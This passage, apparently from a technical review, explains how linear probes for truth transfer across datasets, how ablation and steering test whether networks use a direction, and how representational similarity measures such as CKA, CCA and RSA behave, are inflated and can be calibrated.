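The blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports one of the broadest tests. It covers about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight ways of finding a truth direction, 18 datasets and 10 layers. The datasets ranged from statements about cities to film reviews. The measure of transfer was a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset.

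In the middle and late layers, 36 per cent of probes averaged more than 80 per cent of the accuracy of the best probe for each dataset. The highest average was 92.8 per cent, from a difference-in-means probe, even though its training data were about classifying encyclopedia entries. This measure is somewhat generous, because if the best probe for a yes-or-no dataset is 60 per cent accurate, random guessing reaches 83 per cent of its accuracy. Even so, the results are good evidence that directions for truth can transfer between quite different tasks.

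Most of the methods had similar averages. The clear exception was linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference in means for how the activations vary together. It did better than the difference in means on the training dataset and worse on other datasets, as expected from the earlier two-unit example, because the correction helps only while the correlations between units stay the same.

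Mishra and colleagues found a similar but smaller advantage for the difference in means. Its AUROC fell by 0.075 on average across new writing styles, compared with 0.095 for logistic regression. On clinical notes, the hardest style, the difference in means had an AUROC 0.070 higher than logistic regression. They suggest that logistic regression fits the textbook style too closely because of the penalty on its weights. That seems unlikely, because a stronger penalty moves the direction towards the difference in means. Logistic regression's correction for covariance is a more likely cause.

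In the study of rhetorical questions, trained probes were clearly better within the Twitter data, but neither method clearly transferred better. Overall, the difference in means seems to transfer at least as well as a trained probe, and sometimes a little better. Training data often matters more than the method. When Mishra and colleagues trained logistic probes on all four styles, the AUROC on the three non-textbook styles rose by an average of 0.061.

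### Removing or adding a direction

To test whether the network uses a direction, the researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Removing a direction w means replacing each activation vector x with

x − (w · x/‖w‖²) w,

so that its projection onto w becomes zero. Adding the direction means replacing x with x + αw, where α sets the strength.

Removing a trained probe's direction may leave much of the feature behind. In the two-unit example, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the best probe has the direction (1, −0.8). After this direction is removed, the class means are still 1.25 apart, and a new probe can classify 68 per cent of inputs correctly. Removing the difference in means, (2, 0), leaves only the second unit, which contains no information about the feature, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

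Sampling error causes the same problem for a difference in means. If a researcher removes the direction estimated from 100 examples per class in the 4,096-unit layer, the true class means are still 4.4 apart. A new probe trained on enough data could reach almost 99 per cent accuracy. A researcher should therefore train a new probe after the removal and test it on new data before concluding that the network can work without the feature.

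A test that needs less computation uses the derivative of the output along the direction, which gives the effect of a very small step without taking one. TCAV, a popular version for image networks, takes a direction for a concept such as stripes and a class such as zebras. It reports the share of zebra pictures for which a small step towards stripes would raise the network's zebra score. A share near 1 suggests that stripes count in favour of the class, and a share near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

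This share can be unstable even when the direction is stable. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that a researcher may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. If the true derivative is close to zero, tiny errors in the direction can change the sign of the computed derivative, and more examples don't necessarily help. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a derivative near zero counts as about one half.

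### Why decodable information may go unused

If a unit in the next layer has weights a, adding αw to the activations changes the unit's weighted sum by α(a · w). If w is at right angles to the weights of every unit in that layer, the addition has no effect there, even if a probe can accurately predict the feature from w. In a transformer, the information also stays in the residual stream, where later layers may or may not use it.

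Information can also reach the next layer and be lost later. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that a later layer can map two well-separated groups of activations to the same output, for example if a large negative bias sets all its units to zero. Instead of probing the activations, they propose probing a summary of how the output responds to small changes in them. In a controlled test with coloured pictures of clothing, this made probes less likely to pick up colour that the network didn't use.

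A network can carry information it doesn't use because nothing in training removed it. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues inserted a property at random into half of the inputs, and probes could decode it. The untrained networks studied by Lampinen and colleagues are an extreme case, since they had not learned to use any information.

However, an intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the feature is unused. A network might keep two copies of a feature and respond if either is present, so removing one copy would change nothing. To rule this out, the researcher has to remove both copies together.

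### What a successful intervention leaves open

Suppose the network uses a direction g, so that its output changes by g · (change in x), where x is the activations. Adding the extracted direction w with strength α then changes the output by α(g · w). Any direction with a positive inner product with g can produce the same change in output as g, given enough strength. If the cosine between w and g is 0.48, the researcher needs only 1/0.48 = 2.1 times the strength that g would need. So if adding w at one strength changes the output as expected, that is weak evidence that the network itself uses w.

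Comparing the effects of directions of equal length, including random ones, is more informative. The researcher should also measure unrelated behaviour, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network. But a direction can pass both tests because it contains something correlated with the feature. This may be why the direction for likely text in Marks and Tegmark's experiment made false statements look true.

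The steering test by Yao and colleagues leaves a similar doubt. While Qwen3-32B wrote follow-up questions to 400 Twitter contexts, they added a difference in means from the Twitter data to its activations. GPT-5.1 rated each question from 1, for purely informational, to 10, for strongly rhetorical. The average rating rose with steering strength and reached about 7 in several layers. Yao and colleagues took this as evidence that the direction captures rhetorical intent. But under the rating instructions, a persuasive tone and tag questions, such as "isn't it?", also counted toward a higher rating, so a direction for the form of a question could have produced much of the same rise.

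Even an intervention on the right feature may not show where the network processes it. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of removing part-of-speech information from an early layer. The network's performance would suffer even if it processed that information several layers later.

A more decisive experiment would use cases in which the rival explanations predict different results. For rhetorical questions, the researcher could keep the form of the question fixed and vary only whether the speaker wants an answer. Steering with a direction for intent should change the model's reply, such as by making it treat a sincere "Who would ever agree with this?" as a criticism, while steering with a direction for form should have little effect.

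## Comparing the representations of two networks

Researchers also want to know whether two systems represent the same inputs in similar ways. The systems might be two copies of a network that started training from different random weights, a small model and a large one, or a network and a brain. The researcher presents the same n inputs to both and gets two data matrices, X with p columns and Y with q columns. A representational similarity measure turns these into one number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty such measures, and these measures can give completely conflicting results for the same pair of networks.

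### Why units don't match up

Correlating unit 1 in one network with unit 1 in the other, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on does not work because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Training from random weights does not tie a particular feature to a particular unit number, and the two layers may have different numbers of units.

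Li and colleagues paired each unit in one network with the unit it correlated with most in the other. But two layers can carry the same information without having any matching units. Suppose the inputs have two independent properties, a and b, each with variance 1. One network has the units a and b, and the other has (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. No unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other. Yet the second layer is the first rotated by 45 degrees, so the distance between any two inputs is the same in both, and a linear probe can recover a and b equally well from either.

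Matching units makes more sense when individual units are meaningful, as Cammarata argues most MLP neurons are. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors in which each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Treating rotated versions of these vectors as equivalent would ignore the axes that make them interpretable.

### Changes that leave a score the same

A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to X or Y leaves the score the same. Four kinds of change matter most:

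- A rotation multiplies X by a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I. It turns or reflects activation space and keeps all distances and angles. Reordering the units is a special case.
- Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number.
- A shift adds the same vector to every row.
- An invertible linear transformation multiplies X by any invertible matrix A. It can stretch some directions and shrink others, but it never removes one entirely.

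The formulas below apply after subtracting each unit's mean from its column. ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M.

### Comparing tables of distances or inner products

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience, avoids matching units by comparing the inputs with one another. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists:

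RSA = correlation of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of inputs.

The score is high if inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. Many researchers use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

Rotations, uniform scaling and shifts leave RSA unchanged when it uses Euclidean (straight-line) distances. Kriegeskorte and colleagues instead compared two inputs by the correlation between their rows, which involves subtracting each row's average over the units. A rotation can change that average, so it can also change the score. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes RSA as invariant to rotations without mentioning that this depends on the distance.

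Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. The matrix XXᵀ is a table of the inner products between all pairs of inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is written out as one long vector, which works out as

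CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Up to a constant factor, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, so the units don't need to be paired. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotations, uniform scaling and shifts don't affect it. Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity, such as one that falls off quickly with distance. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with both versions in most of their experiments.

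RSA and CKA come from different fields, but Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that they are almost the same method. The squared distance between two inputs is

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = xᵢ · xᵢ + xⱼ · xⱼ − 2xᵢ · xⱼ.

The first term is constant along each row of the distance table, and the second is constant along each column. Subtracting the mean of every row and column removes both and leaves −2 times the inner products. The cosine between two distance tables centred in this way therefore equals linear CKA.

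The centring can change the score a lot. Suppose two networks have one unit each, and three inputs produce activations of −1, 0 and 1 in the first and 1, −2 and 1 in the second. The two units are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances for the three pairs of inputs are 1, 4 and 1 in the first network and 9, 0 and 9 in the second. The cosine between these two lists is 1/3 without centring, and their correlation, which centres them, is −1. A researcher could call either 1/3 or −1 an RSA score. CKA also has variants, as Muttenthaler and colleagues note in their framework paper. Some researchers report 1 − CKA, others the arccosine of CKA, and others a version that counts only nearest neighbours.

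### Fitting a map between the networks

In canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the researcher looks for a direction w in the first network and a direction v in the second whose projections correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv).

The next pair of directions has to give projections that are uncorrelated with the first ones, and so on until the smaller network has no dimensions left. A common score is the mean of the squared correlations,

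CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²)/p,

where p is the number of units in the smaller network. Any invertible linear transformation leaves this score unchanged, because the fitted weights can undo it. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), CCA counts two representations as similar when they span the same linear subspace.

Linear regression predicts every unit in one network from all the units in the other. The score is the share of the variation in Y that the best linear map from X explains:

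R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖², with the minimum over all matrices W.

An invertible linear transformation of X doesn't change the score, but one applied to Y can, because it alters how much of Y's total variation lies in each direction. The score also depends on which network predicts the other. If one network has only the unit a and another has a and b, the first explains half of the variation in the second, but the second explains all of the variation in the first.

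The Procrustes distance allows only a rotation:

min ‖XQ − Y‖, with the minimum over all rotations Q.

A distance of 0 means the two sets of points have the same shape and size. If the networks have different numbers of units, the researcher can add columns of zeros to the smaller matrix. Shifts and uniform scaling change the distance unless the researcher first centres both matrices and scales them to the same total size.

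Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs lie closest together. For each input i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one:

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / |N_X(i) ∪ N_Y(i)|.

If the networks share 5 of an input's 10 nearest neighbours, its overlap is 5/15, or 1/3. Most researchers find neighbours by cosine similarity, which rotations and uniform scaling leave unchanged. Shifts can change cosine similarity, though they do not affect Euclidean distances. Moving two distant clusters further apart usually does not change the overlap, but it can change RSA and CKA considerably.

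| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Shift | Any invertible linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distances) | Same score | Same score | Same score | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Same score | Same score | Same score | Can change |
| CCA | Same score | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Linear regression | Same score | Same score | Same score | Same score only if applied to the predictor |
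| Procrustes distance | Same score | Same score after rescaling | Same score after centring | Can change |
| Neighbour overlap (cosine) | Same score | Same score | Can change | Can change |

### The case for and against ignoring scale

Researchers disagree about the last column of the table. Raghu and colleagues argued that a measure should be invariant to every invertible linear transformation, because the next layer can undo such a transformation. For example, halving a unit's outgoing weights compensates for doubling its activation.

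Kornblith and colleagues raised three objections. The first is that any measure with this invariance gives the same score for almost any activations if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. For a layer with 4,096 units, a researcher would need more than 4,096 inputs to learn anything from the score.

Their second objection is that training isn't invariant in this way. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions with high variance, so stretching a direction can change what a network learns next even if it doesn't change the current output. Their third is that the scale of directions seems to be informative, since networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignores scale gives two networks that match only in these large components the same score as two that match only in tiny ones.

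To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random weights. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent and mean squared CCA 10.6 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

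This result did not hold for every kind of network. On transformers, all the measures did better than chance, and CCA was among the best. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar. That is plausible for networks with identical designs, but the test doesn't help in choosing a measure for networks with different designs.

The formulas show how closely CKA and CCA are related. Let uᵢ be the inputs' scores on the i-th principal component of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the sum of the squared scores before scaling. Define vⱼ and μⱼ in the same way for Y. Then

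CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²).

CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between the two networks' components, but CKA weights each overlap by the variances of the two components. Two intermediate methods also reduce the influence of low-variance components. SVCCA drops them before applying CCA, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations.

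### Ninety-nine units against one

In their framework paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 99 per cent of one system's units encode signal A and 1 per cent encode signal B, while the other system has the reverse proportions. For example, each system could have 100 units, and the signals could be independent and noiseless, each with a variance of 1.

Every unit in the second system is a copy of some unit in the first, so linear regression predicts it perfectly and R² is 1. CCA finds two pairs of projections, one for each signal, both with a correlation of 1. (The other 98 dimensions are duplicates, so the score is an average over two correlations.)

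For linear CKA, let a and b be the lists of the two signals' values over the n inputs. The tables of inner products are

XXᵀ = 99aaᵀ + bbᵀ and YYᵀ = aaᵀ + 99bbᵀ.

The two signals are uncorrelated, so only matching terms contribute to the inner product of the tables. Leaving out the factor n², which cancels, this is 99 × 1 + 1 × 99 = 198. The squared length of each table is 99² + 1² = 9,802. Linear CKA is therefore

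198/9,802 ≈ 0.02.

The other measures give low scores too, but not the same ones.

| Measure | Score for the two systems |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, CCA | 1 |
| Cosine after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.20 |
| Neighbour overlap, with Euclidean distances and very many inputs | about 0.07 |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 |
| RSA, correlating squared distances | about 0.02 |

The Procrustes figure is ten times as high as CKA because it depends on the signals' standard deviations, while CKA depends on their variances. The Procrustes figure is 1.27 when expressed as a distance between matrices scaled to length 1, close to the maximum of 1.41.

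Both scores are correct, because they measure different things. The score of 1 means that linear probes can read the same features from both systems. The score of 0.02 means that the two systems lay out the inputs very differently. Two inputs that differ only in A are far apart in the first system and close together in the second. Regression or CCA is better for finding out whether B is available at all, and CKA or RSA is better for finding out what most of the activity in a layer is about.

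With noise, the difference in layout would also affect decoding. Suppose every unit has independent noise with a variance of 1. In the first system, the average of the 99 units for A predicts A with an R² of 0.99, but the single unit for B predicts B with an R² of 0.5. In the second system the two values are swapped, so regression between the systems would no longer give a perfect score.

Two networks can carry the same two signals in different numbers of units. If one network has m units for the first signal and one for the second, the other network has the reverse, and the signals are uncorrelated with equal variance, then linear CKA is 2m/(m² + 1), which approaches zero as m grows. The two networks could still produce identical outputs, because the next layer's weights can compensate for the difference. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that networks computing the same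 function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

### Similarity as agreement between probes

A researcher could also compare two networks by training a linear probe for the same feature in each and checking whether the probes make the same predictions. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed that the probes' average agreement over random features is one of the measures above, either linear CKA or CCA, depending on the penalty used in training.

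Let z be the target, a list with one number for each input. A probe with weights w predicts Xw. The best weights are those that maximise

(1/n) z · Xw − ½[(a/n)‖Xw‖² + b‖w‖²].

The first term is large when the predictions line up with the target. The number a (no longer a signal here) sets the penalty on large outputs, and b sets the penalty on large weights. With a = 1 and b = λ, this is ridge regression. Setting the derivative to zero gives

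w = (1/n)(aC + bI)⁻¹Xᵀz, where C = XᵀX/n.

The predictions are therefore Xw = K_X z, with

K_X = (1/n)X(aC + bI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

In the same way, the second network's probe predicts K_Y z. The inner product of the two lists of predictions is

(K_X z) · (K_Y z) = zᵀK_X K_Y z = Σᵢⱼ (K_X K_Y)ᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ.

Now suppose the target is random. Each of its values has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the values for different inputs are uncorrelated. The average of zᵢzⱼ is then 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal entries remain:

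average inner product = Tr(K_X K_Y),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by √(Tr(K_X²) × Tr(K_Y²)) gives a score between 0 and 1.

If the only penalty is on the weights (a = 0), K_X is XXᵀ times a constant. The score is then the cosine between the two tables of inner products, which is linear CKA. If the only penalty is on the outputs (a = 1 and b = 0), K_X becomes

X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ,

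which projects the target onto the predictions that a linear probe of X can make. An invertible linear transformation of the units doesn't change this matrix. For networks with the same number of units, the score is now the mean squared correlation from CCA.

For a yes-or-no feature, ridge regression with these two penalties gives the difference in means at one extreme and the unpenalised probe at the other. Linear CKA can therefore be read as the average agreement between two networks' difference-in-means directions, and CCA as the average agreement between their unpenalised probes.

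In the 99-to-1 example, suppose a random target contains α parts of signal A and β parts of signal B. Apart from a constant, the difference-in-means method predicts 99α parts of A and β parts of B in the first system, and α parts of A and 99β parts of B in the second. These predictions usually point in very different directions. Fully fitted probes recover α and β exactly in both systems, so their predictions always agree.

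### When only some features matter

The derivation assumes that a target's values for different inputs are uncorrelated, so even two nearly identical photographs of the same cat get unrelated values. Real features usually have related values for similar inputs. For example, a feature that records whether a picture shows an animal has the same value for all photographs of cats.

Harvey and colleagues also give the formula for other targets. If K_z is the table of the average values of zᵢzⱼ, the average inner product becomes

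Tr(K_X K_z K_Y).

A researcher can choose K_z so that similar inputs tend to have similar values, or so that all the targets depend on a few features of interest.

This choice can greatly change the result. If only signal A matters in the 99-to-1 example, the first system's predictions are 99 times as large as the second's but otherwise identical, so the normalised score is 1. The same is true if only B matters. Linear CKA is low because the systems differ in the relative strength of the two signals, even though they match on each one separately. The normalised score also falls if the targets depend even slightly on the other signal. If A makes up 99 per cent of the variance that the targets take from the two signals and B makes up 1 per cent, the score is about 0.10.

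A researcher studying a particular feature can therefore get a more useful answer by comparing probes for that feature than by computing a general similarity score. Harvey and colleagues suggest such comparisons for testing specific hypotheses. Their theory covers linear regression, and they leave classifiers such as logistic regression to future work.

The theory also explains why Procrustes distance is a stricter measure than agreement between probes. Scale K_X and K_Y so that their diagonals each sum to 1, and let D be the average squared difference between the two probes' predictions. The Procrustes distance P between the correspondingly scaled representations then satisfies

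P² ≤ √(R × D),

where R is roughly the number of dimensions over which K_X and K_Y differ. If D is 0.01, P² can be at most 0.14 when R is 2, but it can be as high as 1 when R is 100, out of a maximum of 2. Many small differences between two networks can thus add up to a large Procrustes distance while hardly affecting the average probe. In the other direction, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the probes' predictions are close on average.

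### Fitting a network to human judgments

Researchers also fit linear maps to bring a network's representations closer to human judgments. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million responses from 5,301 online workers, who had picked the odd one out of three pictured objects. The pictures covered 1,854 kinds of object. Some choices are obvious, such as a candelabra next to a cat and a dog, but people disagree about others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of this disagreement, no model could match more than about 67 per cent of the choices. Guessing would match 33 per cent.

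To get a network's choice, the researchers found the two pictures whose activations had the highest cosine and took the third as the odd one out. They then trained a square matrix W to make the similarities

sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ)

predict the human choices. The predicted probability that people would find i and j the most similar was exp(sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all three pairs. A penalty kept the weights small, and the test used only objects that were absent from the training set.

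The transformation brought the networks substantially closer to human choices. The best ones, which had learned from images paired with text or from a very large collection of labelled images, reached 60 to 61.5 per cent. The same matrix also improved RSA scores on two datasets that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

The information may already have been in the networks. A linear transformation can only change how much each direction counts, so it can't create a feature that no linear readout of the activations could recover. In the 99-to-1 example, multiplying the first system's only unit for B by about 10 would make B count as much as A. If people care about B, the transformed system would match them better without having learned anything new about the pictures. The improvement on new objects and on a different task supports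 this interpretation.

The other reading is that a fitted map is too flexible a test of similarity. ResNet-50's last layer before the output has 2,048 units, so W would have about 4.2 million weights, nearly three times the number of responses. The human data determine these weights, so some of the similarity after fitting comes from the human data rather than the network. Fitting can also hide real differences. In the 99-to-1 example, the right W would make the two systems identical. In the experiment, the transformation reduced the differences in accuracy between networks trained with different objectives.

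The framework paper also cites work by Conwell and colleagues as evidence that even linear regression can be too flexible, and it warns that a nonlinear map between two high-dimensional spaces probably exists whether or not the spaces are similar. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of similarity until researchers test it on new data. For every measure that needs fitting, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* splits the inputs into five parts, fits the map on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring.

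The results on new objects make the first reading more convincing as a claim about information. Even the best networks stayed below the 64 per cent achieved by a model built directly from the human choices, whereas a map flexible enough to fit anything would have closed that gap. The concepts of food and animals were easy to recover, while sports equipment and royal objects were much harder, especially for networks trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

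But only the scores without W can show whether, before the transformation, the networks organised the pictures as people do. Researchers should report the scores with and without W. Fitting the same kind of matrix to an untrained network would show how much of the improvement depends on what the network learned in training.

Transforming a representation to match human judgments can also make it less useful for other tasks. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) found this trade-off using a larger set of 4.7 million responses. It therefore compares a naive transformation, trained only to match the choices, with one called gLocal, which also tries to preserve the network's own similarities between nearby images. Choices among three different kinds of object provide little information about how to tell apart two breeds of dog, so training on them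 alone does nothing to preserve the directions that distinguish the breeds. A later method, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), also fits how uncertain people are about each choice, treating a candelabra next to a cat and a dog as a clearer case than one next to a knife and a table.

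## When similarity scores mislead

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated two tables of independent random numbers to simulate the responses of two networks, each with 8,192 units, to 200 inputs. The tables' linear CKA was still 0.976 out of a possible 1. The setting was realistic, because REEF, a published method for detecting copied language models, also computes CKA on 200 inputs.

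Similarity scores are also misleading when researchers search many layers for the best match, use an unrepresentative dataset, include outliers or record only some of the units. Some of these errors raise the score and others lower it.

### Few inputs and many units

The figure of 0.976 follows from the formula for linear CKA, which divides ‖YᵀX‖² by ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖. Suppose both networks have d units, and all activations are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each entry of YᵀX adds up, over the n inputs, one unit's activation times another's. These sums are zero on average, but any particular sum is a little above or below zero, and its square averages n − 1. With d² pairs of units,

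average ‖YᵀX‖² = (n − 1)d².

In XᵀX, each of the d(d − 1) pairs of different units also contributes n − 1. Each unit paired with itself contributes (n − 1)(n + 1), so the total is

average ‖XᵀX‖² = (n − 1)d(n + d).

The same holds for Y, and the expected CKA is roughly

(n − 1)d² / [(n − 1)d(n + d)] = d/(n + d).

With 200 inputs and 8,192 units, this is 8,192/8,392 = 0.976.

Similarity scores can also be high because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. Each network's table of inner products therefore has large numbers on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else, so any two such tables look alike.

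Genuine similarity doesn't protect a score from this inflation. Suppose each unit in one network correlates equally strongly with one unit in the other, so that CKA would be c with unlimited inputs. With n inputs, the expected score is about

(cn + d)/(n + d).

| Inputs (4,096 units) | Score if the networks are unrelated | Score if the true CKA is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
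| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, in this setting, CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider, no matter how weak the true similarity is. A network can therefore seem more similar to others just because it is wider.

Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the inflation smaller. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the number of units in d/(n + d) gives way to an effective number of dimensions,

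D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The effective dimension D equals d if all the variances are the same, and it is close to 1 if a single component dominates. A network with 8,192 units but only 50 effective dimensions would have an expected chance score of 50/250 = 0.2 on 200 inputs.

### Debiased estimators

Since the diagonal causes the problem, one solution is to leave it out. Let K and L be the two tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows, and let k and l be the sums of all their entries. An estimator that Song and colleagues published in 2012 is

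H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + kl/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ] / [n(n − 3)].

The first term compares the tables entry by entry, and the other two replace subtracting the means. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) divided by √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). For the random tables with 200 inputs, debiasing lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001. The debiased score can be slightly negative when the networks are unrelated.

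Papers that report "CKA" may therefore have computed different quantities. REEF uses the standard version, while *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) uses the debiased one to compare brain regions. Chun and colleagues designed a third version that also tries to correct for the sampling of units. In one test with a real shared signal, it stayed near its maximum where debiased CKA was far lower. The kernel also affects the score. A very narrow kernel makes almost every off-diagonal entry close to zero, and raw scores then approach 1. Two published scores are comparable only if the papers state the estimator, the kernel, the number of inputs and the number of units.

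Debiasing lowered scores much less for real language models. Tang and colleagues repeated REEF's procedure on seven pairs of models, each a base model and the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The average score fell from 0.718 to 0.646 between models from different pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 within pairs, and the two groups of scores still overlapped. One small Qwen model scored higher with a larger Qwen model of another generation (0.685) than with its own instruction-trained version (0.674). The small and larger models came from the same company and may have shared training data, but a high CKA is still poor evidence that one model is a copy of another.

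### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Debiased formulas exist for only a few measures. Gröger and colleagues describe a correction that works for any of them, called null calibration. It estimates the chance level from the researcher's own data:

1. Compute the similarity score s as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's activations in the first network are paired with a random input's activations in the second, and compute the score again.
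3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times.
4. Sort all the scores, including the original, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and τ is the 191st from the bottom.
5. Rescale the original score to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

Shuffling changes only the pairing, so the shuffled scores show the scores unrelated networks would get if they had the same widths, variances and number of inputs. Calibration leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged, and if the networks are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5 per cent of the time.

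In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, 4,096 units and a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score was 0.853 and the chance level 0.804. Rescaling gives

(0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.25,

which is the true value. (The threshold is slightly higher than the average chance score, so in practice the result would be slightly lower.) This explains why, in experiments, calibrated CKA closely matched the debiased version. The extra computation is small for CKA, because a shuffle only reorders a table that the researcher has already computed. With 200 shuffles it took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

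The permutation test assumes that any pairing of inputs would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. This assumption fails if the inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video, so the researcher then has to shuffle within groups or move whole groups together.

A calibrated score above zero also only rules out that the networks are unrelated. Two networks that respond mainly to sentence length would score above zero. Untrained networks are therefore a useful second baseline. Tang and colleagues found an average debiased CKA of 0.69 between seven language models from different pairs, and 0.46 after they replaced all the weights with random ones. So part of the similarity between trained models probably comes from their shared design and from the sentences themselves.

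### Taking the best of many pairs of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A network with 32 layers and one with 24 give 768 pairs. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 768 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. For two networks with two layers each, the highest of the four scores would be only about 1 standard deviation above the average. Deeper networks therefore get higher reported scores by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still grows with depth.

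Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't solve this. Each unrelated pair has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its own threshold, so if all 768 pairs were unrelated, about 38 would still exceed theirs. The researcher has to calibrate the maximum itself by recomputing all 768 scores after each shuffle, keeping only the highest, and setting the threshold from these maxima. They have to apply the same shuffle to every layer, because separate shuffles would remove the similarity between neighbouring layers and give the wrong chance level.

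Gröger and colleagues tested this on random data with between 2 and 128 layers per network. The raw maximum similarity score rose with the number of layers, even though the data had no real similarity to detect. Calibrating each pair of layers separately left some inflation, while calibrating the maximum removed it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Both errors affect the evidence for a well-known claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. Much of their evidence was that more capable language models had higher similarity scores with image networks. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties raise raw scores by chance.

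To check the claim, Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,024 images and their captions. They compared 12 language models with 17 image networks, for a total of 204 pairs. For the language models, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in a caption. For each pair of networks, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. The number of units, d, ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs, n, to eight times n. For unrelated activations with equal variances, d/(n + d) gives a chance score of 0.16 at the low end of this range and 0.89 at the high end.

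The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. This version of neighbour overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of neighbours considered.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
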